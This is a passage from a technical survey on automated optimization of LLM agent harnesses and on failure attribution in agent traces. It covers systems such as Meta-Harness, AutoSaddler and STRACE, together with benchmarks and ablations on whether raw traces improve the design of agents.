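GEPA fixes in advance what the model will read. That works well when a run is short and the cause of a failure is close to its effect. But in a harness, a decision about what to keep in memory may only cause trouble many steps later. Meta-Harness, by Lee and colleagues, therefore lets the designer choose what to read. The designer is a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and it searches a directory of files with ordinary text tools such as grep, which finds lines containing a given phrase.

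The algorithm takes a set of search tasks, a fixed model for the agents to use and a few starting harnesses:

1. Test every starting harness on the search tasks. Save its code, scores and traces in a directory of its own.
2. Let the designer search all the directories and form a hypothesis about why earlier harnesses failed.
3. Have it write one or more new harnesses.
4. Check that each new harness loads and runs on a few examples. Discard any that don't.
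5. Test the others on the search tasks, using a program outside the designer's control, and save their code, scores and traces.
6. Go back to step 2 until the set number of iterations is over.
7. Keep every harness that no other one beats on all the measured goals, such as accuracy and prompt length. Test these on the held-out tasks, if there are any.

The designer is free to make a small edit to the latest harness, return to an old one or start afresh. Its instructions specify which files it may change and what it must produce, but not how to diagnose problems. Lee and colleagues found that improving these instructions helped the search more than adding iterations did. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations and takes a few hours.

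Lee and colleagues estimate that earlier methods worked with between 100 and 30,000 tokens per step, whereas one evaluation here can produce 10 million. The designer reads only a selection of these. In a ten-iteration search on the command-line benchmark TerminalBench-2, it opened a median of 82 files per iteration. About 41% of these were code from earlier harnesses, 40% were traces, and only 6% were files of scores.

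The clearest test used text classification. An agent receives labelled examples one at a time, chooses what to store in memory, and then labels new texts. After a search through 40 candidates, the chosen harness averaged 48.6% accuracy on held-out texts from three datasets, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed harness. It added 11,400 tokens to the prompt, while ACE added 50,800. It was more accurate than ACE at predicting criminal charges (45% against 29%) and identifying diseases (86.8% against 77.8%), but slightly less accurate on a chemistry task (14% against 16%). The chosen harness lists all the possible labels, shows one relevant example of each, and then shows pairs of similar texts with different labels. On nine other datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE.

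The other results are less striking. In olympiad mathematics, a harness that looks up solved problems improved accuracy by 4.7 points on average across five models, four of which were not used in the search. But ordinary keyword retrieval already gave 3.4 of those points. On TerminalBench-2 with Opus 4.6, the best harness solved 76.4% of tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the stronger of the two hand-made harnesses the search started from. Here Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final test. They checked the code for strings copied from particular tasks, but that can't rule out subtler overfitting.

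### One diagnosis in full

The log of a TerminalBench-2 search contains the designer's reasoning at each iteration. The designer first hypothesized that pieces of an end-of-command marker were leaking into the text shown to the model, which then got stuck in loops without calling any tools. So the first candidate removed the markers and broke off such loops. It also added a new prompt with instructions to clean up, and a checklist for verifying the agent's work. This candidate scored 58.9%, down from 64.4% for Terminus-KIRA in the same search.

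For the second candidate, the designer found another fault by reading the traces. The harness made the agent confirm twice that it had finished, but any command the agent ran to check its work cancelled the first confirmation. Some agents solved a task early and then spent another 15 to 40 or more steps repeatedly verifying it. The designer removed the double confirmation and kept the marker fix and the new prompt. This candidate scored 57.8%.

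Both candidates had a sensible repair in them, and both did worse than the harness they were meant to improve. They had two changes in common, the marker fix and the new prompt, so the scores could not show which was responsible. In the third iteration the designer blamed the prompt. It concluded that the instruction to clean up had led agents to delete things they still needed. It restored the old prompt and kept the marker fix and the loop breaker:

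| Candidate | Marker fix | New prompt | Double confirmation removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-KIRA | no | no | no | 64.4% |
| 1 | yes | yes | no | 58.9% |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | 57.8% |
| 3 | yes | no | no | 63.3% |

Most of the loss disappeared, as the designer's explanation predicted. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The four percentages correspond exactly to 58, 53, 52 and 57 successes in 90 runs. If there were 90 runs, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between candidates 1 and 3 is only four runs. The case against the prompt therefore depends heavily on the designer's account of what the agents did.

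The next three candidates also scored below 64.4%. One stopped the checking commands from cancelling the confirmation, one softened the wording about cleaning up, and one made fewer model calls while the terminal was busy. After six failures, the designer noted that each had changed the prompt, the way the agent finishes, or the processing of terminal output. It decided to leave these unchanged and only add something.

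The seventh candidate runs one shell command before the first model call. The command collects the working directory, a list of files, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. The harness adds this information to the agent's first prompt, which saves the two to four turns the agent would otherwise spend looking for it. This candidate was the best so far, and this step became the main feature of the final harness. The final harness did better than Terminus-KIRA on 7 of the 89 tasks, and those 7 all need specialised software such as chess engines or bioinformatics libraries.

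### Summaries or raw traces

The third iteration also shows that a summary can omit details that turn out to matter, because its writer has to guess which ones will. A model writing a short report after the first candidate could reasonably have said that the marker fix had lowered the score. The prompt change became suspicious only when a second candidate with the same prompt also failed, and by then the designer needed the old code and traces to compare the two candidates.

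Summaries take little compute to read and fit into a single model call. Raw archives require a designer that can navigate thousands of pages of logs, which Lee and colleagues think became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough. In their direct comparison, however, raw traces performed much better than summaries.

Some systems combine the two. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores a diagnosis with the trace of every run. The diagnosis records whether the run succeeded, which of six parts of the harness was mainly at fault, and a short explanation. The six parts are the context given to the model, tools, generation settings, the order of model calls, memory, and output processing. At regular intervals, the system also condenses repeated failures into general patterns. The designer queries the store for what it needs, such as all recent failures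 due to memory, so the amount it reads stays manageable as the store grows.

A mistaken diagnosis can make a run hard to find. If the system has attributed a memory failure to the tools, a query about memory won't return that run. MemoHarness also uses its store after the search is over, adjusting the harness to each new task based on similar past tasks. In a test on Terminal-Bench, it solved 80.6% of the tasks, while Codex, the best of four existing harnesses, solved 72.2%. Because of these adjustments, the result can't be credited to the search alone.

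### AutoSaddler: testing every diagnosis

The six failed edits in the TerminalBench-2 search each had to go through a full evaluation before the designer learned that they did not help. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSaddler*, put cheaper tests first. Their main benchmark is GAIA2, which has everyday assistant tasks on a simulated smartphone, with a different fictional owner for each group of tasks. One iteration goes as follows:

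1. Run the current harness on six training tasks.
2. Have a coding agent read the traces and the harness code, name a likely cause of the failures, consider alternatives and edit the harness. It can't open the evaluation code or the benchmark data.
3. Run the edited harness on the same six tasks.
4. If it passes more of them than before, run it on 65 development tasks that belong to another phone owner.
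5. Have a second agent compare the runs before and after the edit. It sorts the tasks into fixed, regressed, still failing and still passing, where a regressed task is one that passed before and now fails. It adds the reasons to a history of all the edits.
6. Have a third agent build the next harness from this history. It may combine edits from several earlier harnesses.

The diagnosis in step 2 sometimes requires information that isn't in the trace. In one task, the agent had to book a cab based on an earlier ride on 30 September. There were two rides that day, so it should have asked which one the user meant, but it found only the first and booked a van. A single model call that received the trace and the result missed this and attributed the failure to how the agent had identified a contact. The agent had never seen the second ride, so the trace didn't show it. AutoSaddler's coding agent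 opened the cab app's full ride history, found both rides, and added a tool that searches the history by date and place. When Park and colleagues replaced this kind of investigation with a single model call throughout the search, the final agent's success rate on the test tasks dropped from 62.0% to 57.8%.

AutoSaddler also restricts the kind of edit the coding agent may make. In the first half of the search, the agent may change only what the harness can do, for example by adding a tool or altering the main loop. In the second half, it may change only wording, such as prompts and reminders. Without these restrictions, 91.5% of edits were changes of wording. Wording edits fixed 58% of failing tasks and broke 17% of passing ones, while code edits fixed 55% and broke only 8%. Some tasks would switch between passing and failing even without an edit, so the comparison between the two kinds of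 edit is more informative than the rates themselves.

The same randomness makes six tasks a weak test. If an edit has no effect and the agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, the second run will still beat the first nearly 40% of the time. In the GAIA2 search, 20 of 39 edits passed this test, and some were harmful. One added a reminder to a tool that the agent used all the time, and the success rate on the development tasks fell to 33.8%. The system then returned to a harness from seven iterations earlier, which had scored 67.7%, and added selected fixes to it. A few iterations later it reached its best score, 72.3%.

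### Scores still choose the winner

All of the recent systems use traces to help the designer decide what to change, and scores to choose the final agent. GEPA returns the prompts with the highest average on its selection set, and AutoSaddler returns the harness with the highest score on its development tasks. MemoHarness ranks harnesses by their average reward and uses the number of tokens only to break ties. The designer in Meta-Harness can read anything in the archive, but Lee and colleagues choose the final harness by its results on the search tasks.

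The problems of selecting by score therefore remain. AutoSaddler's best harness beat the original by 24.6 points on the development tasks, but by only 9.0 points (62.0% against 53.0%) on 300 test tasks from three other phone owners. Choosing the best of about 20 harnesses on the 65 development tasks would exaggerate the gain even if the search had never adapted to those tasks. The search probably did adapt to them, because the second agent's notes also draw on the development results.

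But leaving out the scores is worse. Park and colleagues repeated the search without using the development tasks to filter edits, though the agents still read traces and took notes. On one group of 112 test tasks, the resulting agent succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the full method and 51.5% for the original agent.

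## Finding the step that caused a failure

A designer that reads traces has to infer what went wrong before it can propose a useful edit. Researchers study this problem separately as failure attribution, which means using the trace of a failed run to identify the component responsible and the step that decided the outcome. A component can be one agent in a team or a part of a single agent, such as its planner.

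### What counts as the cause

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, wrote the definition that most later work builds on. Take a failed run and one of its mistakes. Replace the mistake with a correct action, keep every earlier step, and let the later steps follow from the change. If the new run succeeds, the mistake was decisive. A run can contain several decisive mistakes, and the definition picks the earliest:

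t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0 }

Here τ is the original run, τₜ is the run with step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The responsible component is the one that acted at step t*.

Other papers use similar words for different things, so it helps to keep three terms apart:

- The first error is the earliest mistake of any kind.
- The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success.
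- The point of no return is the earliest mistake after which the run could no longer succeed.

These are three different steps in the following invented trace, where a team of components has to calculate the cost of museum tickets for 46 pupils.

1. Planner: asks the searcher for the ticket price, the calculator for the total, and the checker to compare every figure with its source.
2. Searcher: opens a page of last year's prices by mistake, notices the date and leaves.
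3. Searcher: opens the current page, which lists 6 euros for pupils and 8 euros for adults, and reports a price of 8 euros.
4. Calculator: 46 × 8 = 368.
5. Checker: approves the total without opening the page.
6. Final answer: 368 euros. Expected 276. Failed.

The first error is step 2, but correcting it would have saved only a page visit. The decisive error is step 3, since with the right price the rest of the run would have produced 276. The point of no return is step 5, because until then the checker could still have caught the wrong price. The wrong total first appears in step 4, although the calculator worked correctly. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns about cases like this, where the symptom appears later than the error that caused it.

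The choice of term affects the repair. A designer that blames step 3 might tell the searcher to quote the line it took the price from. One that blames step 5 might change the harness so that the checker can't approve a figure before opening its source, which would also catch mistakes by other components.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use the point of no return. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier meant to catch such errors misses it, they blame the verifier. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, similarly ask for the "first unrecoverable failure", but their annotators looked for the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. In the museum trace, that is step 3, because nobody corrected the price, though it was possible until step 5.

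Zhang and colleagues' wording also has a problem. They adjust the steps after a correction "to ensure correctness", but if all the later steps go right, correcting step 2 would also lead to success. *Error-Propagation Modeling* avoids this by letting the run continue from the corrected step.

A log doesn't contain the corrected run, so anyone who only reads the log has to guess how that run would have gone. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) therefore describes its model judge as approximating the definition. Rerunning the agent from the corrected step is a more direct test, but one success doesn't prove that the step caused the failure, because an agent whose behavior varies between runs might have succeeded on a second attempt without the correction.

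Some researchers avoid choosing a single step. *DCFA* (2026) notes that the task in the TRAIL benchmark is to find every error in a trace. *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty components per run, each with its own steps and types of failure.

### How often models find the step

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated all of these systems except Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents for jobs such as browsing the web and reading files. The tasks were questions that usually need web research. Three experts spent 84 hours in total writing 184 annotations, each naming the component and step that caused a failure and explaining why. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion.

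In 2025, the best methods tested on Who&When identified the component that caused the failure in 53.5% of logs and the step in 14.2%. For the hand-built system, the best method found the right step in fewer than 9% of logs.

Part of the difficulty came from the logs, which recorded each agent's output but not its input. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the Who&When cases impossible to attribute reliably. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which is a single coding agent. It records the full input of every step and includes a copy of the environment, so a method can rerun the agent from any point. When they removed the inputs and the descriptions of the system, step accuracy dropped from 30% to 17%.

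*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Who&When in October 2026. The table gives the best result in each column, and the best Who&When results can come from different models.

| Benchmark | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, reading the trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
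| TraceElephant, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, short logs, October 2026 | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long logs, October 2026 | 82.1% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.6 Terra was best at finding the step that caused a failure in short logs, which average 9 steps, and Claude Opus 4.8 was best in long logs, which average 29. Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the component in both. The test sets contain only 63 short and 28 long logs, so the 39.3% represents 11 long logs and has a standard error of about 9 points. Models have clearly improved since 2025, but their ranking is uncertain.

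Zheng and colleagues also looked for signs that models' internal activations contain information about the faulty step that their answers miss. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the step from these activations. With the small model Qwen 7B, the probe was right in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on annotated logs and the model wasn't. Some of the gap may come from the probe learning the annotators' habits, such as where in a log they tend to place the blame.

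### One failure, several valid causes

These accuracies are calculated on the assumption that every failure has one correct label. However, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that a label depends on what the annotator thinks the agent should have done. In one of its examples, an agent starts by writing code. An analyst who would have searched the web first calls this the mistake, while another finds it acceptable and blames a later step.

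Barke and colleagues relabelled 44 Magentic-One runs from Who&When and chose the same step as the original annotators in only 16. In one run, the original annotators blamed step 3, where the web-browsing agent failed to open some documents. But the agents recovered by switching to the file-reading agent, and Barke and colleagues blamed a later step that used an invented file path. The two groups used different definitions, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Still, a method that matched one group's labels perfectly would score 36% against the other's, a little below what the best model now achieves on the long logs.

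MP-Bench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, preserves experts' disagreements about which steps caused a failure. Three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, without having to reach a consensus. For each step they marked, they gave a reason and described what the agent should have done. The benchmark ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases.

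In and colleagues sampled several answers from a model. These covered many of the experts' different choices and gave similar reasons. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. That is plausible, but a method would score higher if it could give several answers and match any of several labels, even if its judgment were no better. A designer with five plausible causes also has to decide which to act on. The ranking offers a sensible order, but it comes from experts. A designer working alone would have to approximate it, perhaps by counting how often each step appears among its own samples.

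### Ways of searching a trace

The simplest method is to have a model read the log and identify the step. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions. In the first, the model reads the whole log and names a step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first that looks wrong. The third is a binary search, in which the model repeatedly picks the half of the log it thinks contains the mistake, until one step remains. On TraceElephant, reading the whole log found the right step in 28.1% of runs, going step by step in 16.7%, and binary search in 12.9%. Going step by step tends to find the first error rather than the decisive one, and binary search can't recover if the model picks the wrong half.

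The result is different when the goal is to find all the errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the software company Deepchecks that has GPT-5.4 judge each step separately, without stopping early. On the coding traces in TRAIL, 86% of the steps it flagged were real errors, compared with 7% when the same model read each trace in one go. On the web-research traces, the figures were 82% and 29%. This measure doesn't penalise missed errors. It also doesn't require the tool to decide which error mattered, which would involve considering what happened after each one.

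AgentRx, the system built by Barke and colleagues, gives the model evidence before asking for a verdict:

1. Write general constraints based on the agent's tool descriptions and any policy it must follow.
2. Write further constraints based on the task and the trace. For example, if the agent says that a shop offers 11 kinds of T-shirt, a constraint recounts them in the tool's output.
3. Check each constraint at every step to which it applies, using code where possible and a model otherwise.
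4. Log every violation with the evidence for it.
5. Give a judge the trace and the log, in some versions with a checklist of nine failure types. The judge names the step and the type of failure, and may disregard violations that seem irrelevant.

In the museum trace, one constraint could require the reported price to match the pupil price on the page, and another could require the checker to open the page. The log would then contain steps 3 and 5, and the judge would have to choose between them.

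Barke and colleagues tested this on 115 failed runs that they had annotated by hand, which took more than 20 minutes per run. For 29 runs of a customer-service agent, the constraints raised accuracy in finding the step from 32.2% to 54.0%, or about six more runs. That was the best result among several versions, and the version with the checklist and a single verdict reached 48.3%. For 42 runs of an agent that troubleshoots cloud services, accuracy rose only from 80.9% to 83.3%. It was already high because half of these runs had three steps or fewer. For the 44 Magentic-One runs, the constraints didn't help. Adding the violations alone lowered accuracy from 31.8% to 25.0%, probably because a long trace produces many irrelevant violations.

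*From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents STRACE, which shortens long traces before diagnosing the failure. A model first reads the agent's source code and draws a graph of its components. One component depends on another if it uses the other's output or if the other determines whether it runs. STRACE then groups similar failures and keeps a few examples from each group. In each example, it starts where the failure became visible and follows the dependencies backwards, discarding every step that could not have influenced the failure. A model looks for the original mistake in the remaining steps and writes a general rule into the prompt of the component that made the mistake.

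In the museum trace, this would remove step 2 because no later step used last year's prices. It would keep the searcher's report, the calculation and the approval.

Chang and colleagues argue that an optimizer misses earlier causes if it sees only the failing step, and is distracted by noise if it sees the full trace. In one case that supports the first claim, an agent that writes formal proofs about programs kept calling the same repair component until time ran out. STRACE traced the loop to an earlier decision to send the task to that component. In 12 of 25 sampled traces, STRACE moved the blame to an earlier component.

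Their ablation provides much weaker support. On 50 tasks, the agent solved 56% after the full procedure and 54% after an optimizer had seen either the failing step alone or the whole trace, a difference of one task. The full procedure had a clearer benefit in cost, at $2.96 compared with $5.93 using whole traces. Skipping the selection of representative failures mattered more, lowering success to 46% and raising the cost to $8.45. Choosing which failures to read may therefore help more than finding the exact step within each one.

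### Patterns across many traces

Sorting failures into fixed categories can show which faults are common, which a diagnosis of one run can't. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduces such a scheme, called MAST, and applies it to 1,642 traces. It has 14 failure modes, such as stopping too early and ignoring another agent's input, in three groups covering system design, coordination between agents, and checking of results. Expert annotators agreed closely on the labels, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreeing on these labels is easier than agreeing on which step caused a failure, because a MAST label only records that a type of failure occurred somewhere in the run.

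Counting labels only in failed runs can mislead, because successful runs contain mistakes too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compares failed and successful runs of agents that investigate faults. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, the agent wrongly approved a result in 94% of failed runs, but also in 50% of successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%, so the label is a much stronger sign of failure for that model.

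A fixed list also can't include a problem that its creators never saw. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Scale AI that forms hypotheses and tests them on a whole collection of traces. Agents called Scouts read a small sample and suggest patterns. For each promising pattern, an Investigator writes code and uses model calls to check every trace, then compares successful and failed runs. Only confirmed patterns go into the report, each with a count and references to specific traces. A typical analysis costs $44 and takes 48 minutes.

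One agent answered expert-level exam questions with the help of Python. In 94 of its 112 wrong answers that involved code, the program ran without errors but used the wrong mathematical model. In some of these cases, the agent double-checked its work but missed the mistake because it used the same wrong model for the check. In a shorter article about the tool, Manglik, Chatrath and Xue (2026) describe 17 spreadsheet runs that all tried the same Excel setting as a fix and failed. Someone who read only one of these traces could easily have thought the setting was a reasonable idea.

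Agentic CLEAR, by Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer (2026) at IBM, uses a judge model to criticise each step and each complete trace, then groups the comments into recurring problems for each component and for the whole system. In an agent that operates everyday apps, it traced invented functions mainly to the planning components rather than those that carried out the plan, so a developer can see which prompts to edit. The choice of judge matters, because GPT-5 and a smaller open model diagnosed the same behaviour differently.

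Yehudai and colleagues compared the tool's findings with human error labels on 117 traces. The tool scored 0.459 on a measure that penalises both missed and false labels, where 1 is perfect, and random guessing scored 0.288. The judge's scores were good predictors of which runs had succeeded for the everyday apps, but were close to chance for airline customer service. Yehudai and colleagues did not use the findings to repair an agent.

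### What happened when people and programs used the diagnoses

A diagnosis that matches human labels is useful to a designer only if it leads to a better agent. Cemri and colleagues report that changing the workflow of ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, raised its success by 9.4%. In a later tutorial, they used an automatic version of MAST on a simple agent team, replaced a redundant agent with one the team lacked, and improved memory. The new team did 53% better with the same model. Neither example shows what a developer would have achieved without the MAST taxonomy.

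STRACE and Insights Generator have comparisons, measured on tasks that were not used for the diagnosis:

| Diagnosis | Who made the repair | Tasks | Before | After | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRACE | A model, editing prompts | Program proofs | 42.5% | 58.5% | 47.2% with GEPA |
| Insights Generator | 6 engineers | Spreadsheets | 27.0% | 57.4% | 43.2% with a report from Claude Code |
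| Insights Generator | 8 engineers | Professional documents | 19.4% | 20.5% | 18.4% with a report from Claude Code |
| Insights Generator | A coding agent | Spreadsheets | 41–44% | 84% | 78% with no report or traces |

The engineers did not know which tool had written their report. They had an hour and a half for the spreadsheet agent and two hours for the agent that handled professional documents. The advantage on spreadsheets is large and unlikely to be luck (p = 0.016). On professional documents, a much harder benchmark, the average gain over the original agent was one or two tasks out of 144. But all the engineers in a group received the same report, so the experiment compares two particular reports more than two tools. Every engineer also had a report, so the experiment does not measure what they would have done without one.

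The last row does include a comparison without a diagnosis. A coding agent that saw only the source code of the agent being tested improved that agent by about 35 points, and the reports added 6 more on average. In the first of two trials the reports added nothing, as the agent reached 80% with or without them. Many faults in an unpolished agent are apparently visible in its code, or are common enough for a good model to guess.

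### How exact a diagnosis has to be

In a design loop, the designer can reject a diagnosis after the next test. A designer that finds the right step one time in three, like the best method on TraceElephant, would need three attempts on average if its guesses were independent. That is practical when a test takes minutes. It may need more attempts in practice, because a model that has misread a log is likely to misread it the same way again. Small tests also let useless edits through, as AutoSaddler's six-task check did.

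The designer often doesn't need the exact step. It edits prompts, tools and control code, so knowing the right component may be enough, and models identify it in about two thirds of cases or more. A prediction that is a few steps off can also help. In the customer-service runs, AgentRx's prediction was within five steps of the annotated step 84% of the time, which would take the designer to the right part of the log. A failure may also have more than one repair. In the museum trace, either a stricter searcher or a stricter checker would have produced the right answer.

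Precision matters more when tests are slow, as with the 22-hour search on Terminal-Bench, or so noisy that a good edit and a useless one get similar scores. It also matters when a system stores its diagnoses for later use, as MemoHarness does, because one wrong entry can misdirect several edits.

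## Whether reading traces leads to better agents

A diagnosis is worth making only if the designer would not have made the same repair without it. Comparing finished systems, such as GEPA and TextGrad, rarely shows whether the diagnosis helped, because the systems differ in several ways at once. A better-controlled test keeps the designer, tasks and budget the same and hides some of the information. Several groups have run such tests, and the loss from removing traces ranged from large to almost none.

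### Scores, summaries and raw traces

Lee and colleagues ran the test on Meta-Harness with their text-classification tasks. In every version, the designer could read the code and scores of earlier harnesses. One version added summaries written by a language model, and another added the raw traces. The last column counts the harnesses that beat a plain prompt with no examples. A search in this setting tests 40 candidates.

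| What the designer could read | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Harnesses better than a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Code, scores and raw traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

The median harness from the search with raw traces was better than the best harness from either of the other searches. The summaries did not help. Lee and colleagues suspect that the summaries left out the details needed for a diagnosis.

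In a control in the same experiment, the designer revised the starting harness independently each time, with no knowledge of its other attempts. These revisions had a median score of 34.0% and a best score of 44.2%, so knowing the code and scores of earlier attempts gave no clear advantage. El and colleagues found much the same with Meta Agent Search.

All these accuracies were measured on the tasks used in the search, so the best ones are probably inflated. The gap between the medians is harder to explain by luck in testing. But the candidates in one search build on each other, and a good early idea can improve most of the later ones, so 40 candidates are much weaker evidence than 40 separate searches. Text classification also produced the shortest traces of the three settings that Lee and colleagues studied. They expect methods with less information to fall further behind on longer tasks,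 but this comparison does not test that.

### Navigation with very little feedback

Traces might matter most when the environment gives the least feedback. In *EMHO*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) improved the harness of an agent that moves through simulated rooms using camera images. The simulator reports whether a move was valid or blocked, and at the end whether the agent succeeded. Qwen3.8-27B served as both agent and designer, and each search had ten iterations.

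They varied two kinds of information separately: the traces, and the history of earlier edits with their scores. The initial harness succeeded in 60.0% of episodes. The best results on the search tasks were:

| | Without edit history | With edit history |
|---|---|---|
| Without traces | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| With traces | 66.7% | 76.7% |

Traces and edit history both seem to help, with edit history helping slightly more. But every figure is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 episodes. If so, traces account for one or two extra successes and edit history for two or three. Taking the best of ten scores also tends to overstate performance. If ten harnesses each had a 60% chance of success on every episode, the best score would be about 74% by luck alone.

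A designer could learn from the traces that the initial harness often repeated a blocked move. The revised harness cancels the rest of its plan after a blocked move, avoids the same direction and plans again from the new image. On held-out episodes, the share of valid next actions after blocked moves rose from about 44% to 68%. But Lee, Kim and colleagues measured this improvement for the complete method, so it doesn't show that a designer without traces would have missed the repair.

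### Tools for customer service

*AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of traces more carefully. The designer, a coding agent at Netflix running Claude Opus 4.7, can change only the tools that another agent uses. It can edit a tool's description, which the other agent reads before calling the tool, and the code that determines what the tool returns. The designer studies stored traces from training tasks and makes a single round of edits.

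They tested the tools with a GPT-4.1 agent on simulated customer-service conversations, running each toolset 30 times on every held-out task. They compared the results with those of the original tools using a permutation test, which randomly shuffles the labels "original" and "edited" many times and counts how often a difference at least as large as the real one appears.

| Domain | Original tools | Edited with traces | Edited without traces |
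|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 29.5% | 36.75% | 30.4% |
| Airline | 52.2% | 59.2% | 50.3% |
| Retail | 77.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% |

Only the Telecom gain with traces was significant (p = 0.003). The Airline gain was about as large, but its 95% interval runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 17.5. The small fall in Retail is within the noise. Ravichandran and colleagues also ran GEPA on these tools. It returned the Retail toolset unchanged, yet the same tools scored 0.9 points lower when retested.

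Retail may have had few failures that better tool code could fix. A language model examined 24 failed runs in each domain, and Ravichandran and colleagues estimated from its verdicts that better tool code could address failures in 3.1% of all Retail runs and 8.9% of all Telecom runs. Most of the other Retail failures were reasoning errors by an agent that had the information it needed.

One Telecom edit shows the kind of fault that can be fixed. Looking up a customer by phone number returned the identifiers of all that customer's lines, and the agent sometimes inspected only the first one and tried to repair the wrong line. The designer added a tool that looks up the line directly by its phone number.

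The significance tests compare each toolset with the original, so they do not directly compare editing with and without traces. The six-point gap in Telecom is probably too large to be due to chance in testing, but each toolset came from a single run of the designer, and another run might have produced better or worse tools. The gain also did not appear in a broader test, in which the designer worked from traces of five different agent models and the researchers averaged the results over all five. Telecom went from 41.4% to 40.7%, and no domain changed significantly.

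### Sub-scores and error messages

Feedback can be made richer without traces. With *optimize_anything*, Agrawal and colleagues optimized a prompt for analysing facility-support requests. The evaluator scored several aspects of each answer and averaged the scores. The designer received the separate scores in one version and only the average in the other. The search reached a validation score of 0.80 after about 100 runs with the separate scores and about 600 with only the average. The final test scores were 86.3 with the separate scores and 82.5 with only the average.

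This is direct evidence for Hu and colleagues' hope that a better evaluation function could make a search cheaper. It is not evidence about logs, because the evaluator had already produced the marks and the richer version only left them unaveraged.

Agrawal and colleagues ran a similar test on 31 programs for graphics chips. With diagnostic feedback, ten of the programs (32.3%) ran at least 10% faster than the reference version, compared with four (12.9%) when the designer saw only scores. The feedback included compiler errors and failed tests, which are close to what a trace contains. It also included passages from the chip maker's documentation, which the designer could have used without running anything, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the errors and test failures from that of the documentation.

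### A designer that hardly needed the traces

In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) at the software company UiPath provide the strongest contrary evidence. Their prompt optimizer, ReAPO, is a single agent that decides what to inspect and which prompts to edit. It tests its changes on training tasks for five or six rounds and returns the prompts with the highest training score.

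The ablation removed the tools for viewing traces and the results of individual tasks, so the designer saw only the average score after each round. It was run with a strong designer, GPT-5, and a weaker one, GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini carried out the tasks in both cases. The table gives held-out scores on four public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5, all tools | GPT-5, average only | GPT-4.1 mini, all tools | GPT-4.1 mini, average only |
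|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several articles) | 68.2 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 39.3 |
| HoVer (fact checking across articles) | 59.1 | 58.5 | 54.3 | 51.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 52.0 | 51.0 | 50.8 | 50.6 |
| LiveBench (mathematics) | 61.8 | 59.8 | 61.6 | 59.0 |

Without the tools, GPT-5 lost at most two points, and the error margins overlap on all four benchmarks. GPT-4.1 mini lost 29 points on HotpotQA, its entire improvement with the tools, because it found nothing better than the original prompt and kept that. At first its instructions still mentioned the missing tools, and it went on trying to call them until the researchers removed the references.

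In an intermediate version, the designer received a score for each task and the evaluator's comments on failures, but not the task inputs or the traces. This worked no better than giving the designer only the average score, and with GPT-5 the HoVer score was lower, at 55.7. A comment on a wrong answer is probably hard to use without knowing the question.

The results were very different on some business tasks, again with GPT-5 as the designer:

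| Task | Original prompt | Average only | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling meetings | 51.4 | 36.1 | 71.1 |
| Insurance claims | 66.6 | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Routing customer inquiries | 79.8 | 72.3 | 76.3 |
| Database queries | 70.7 | 76.5 | 77.1 |

On a fifth task, answering product questions, the loss was below one point. The 35-point difference in scheduling combines a 20-point gain with the tools and a 15-point loss without them. The 15-point loss is surprising because ReAPO keeps the original prompt unless another scores at least as well in training. The designer must have found a prompt that did well on the training tasks but badly on new ones. Reading the traces might have exposed this problem, though this is a guess. In customer routing, the optimized prompts were worse than the original with or without the tools.

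### Wrong answers that did little harm

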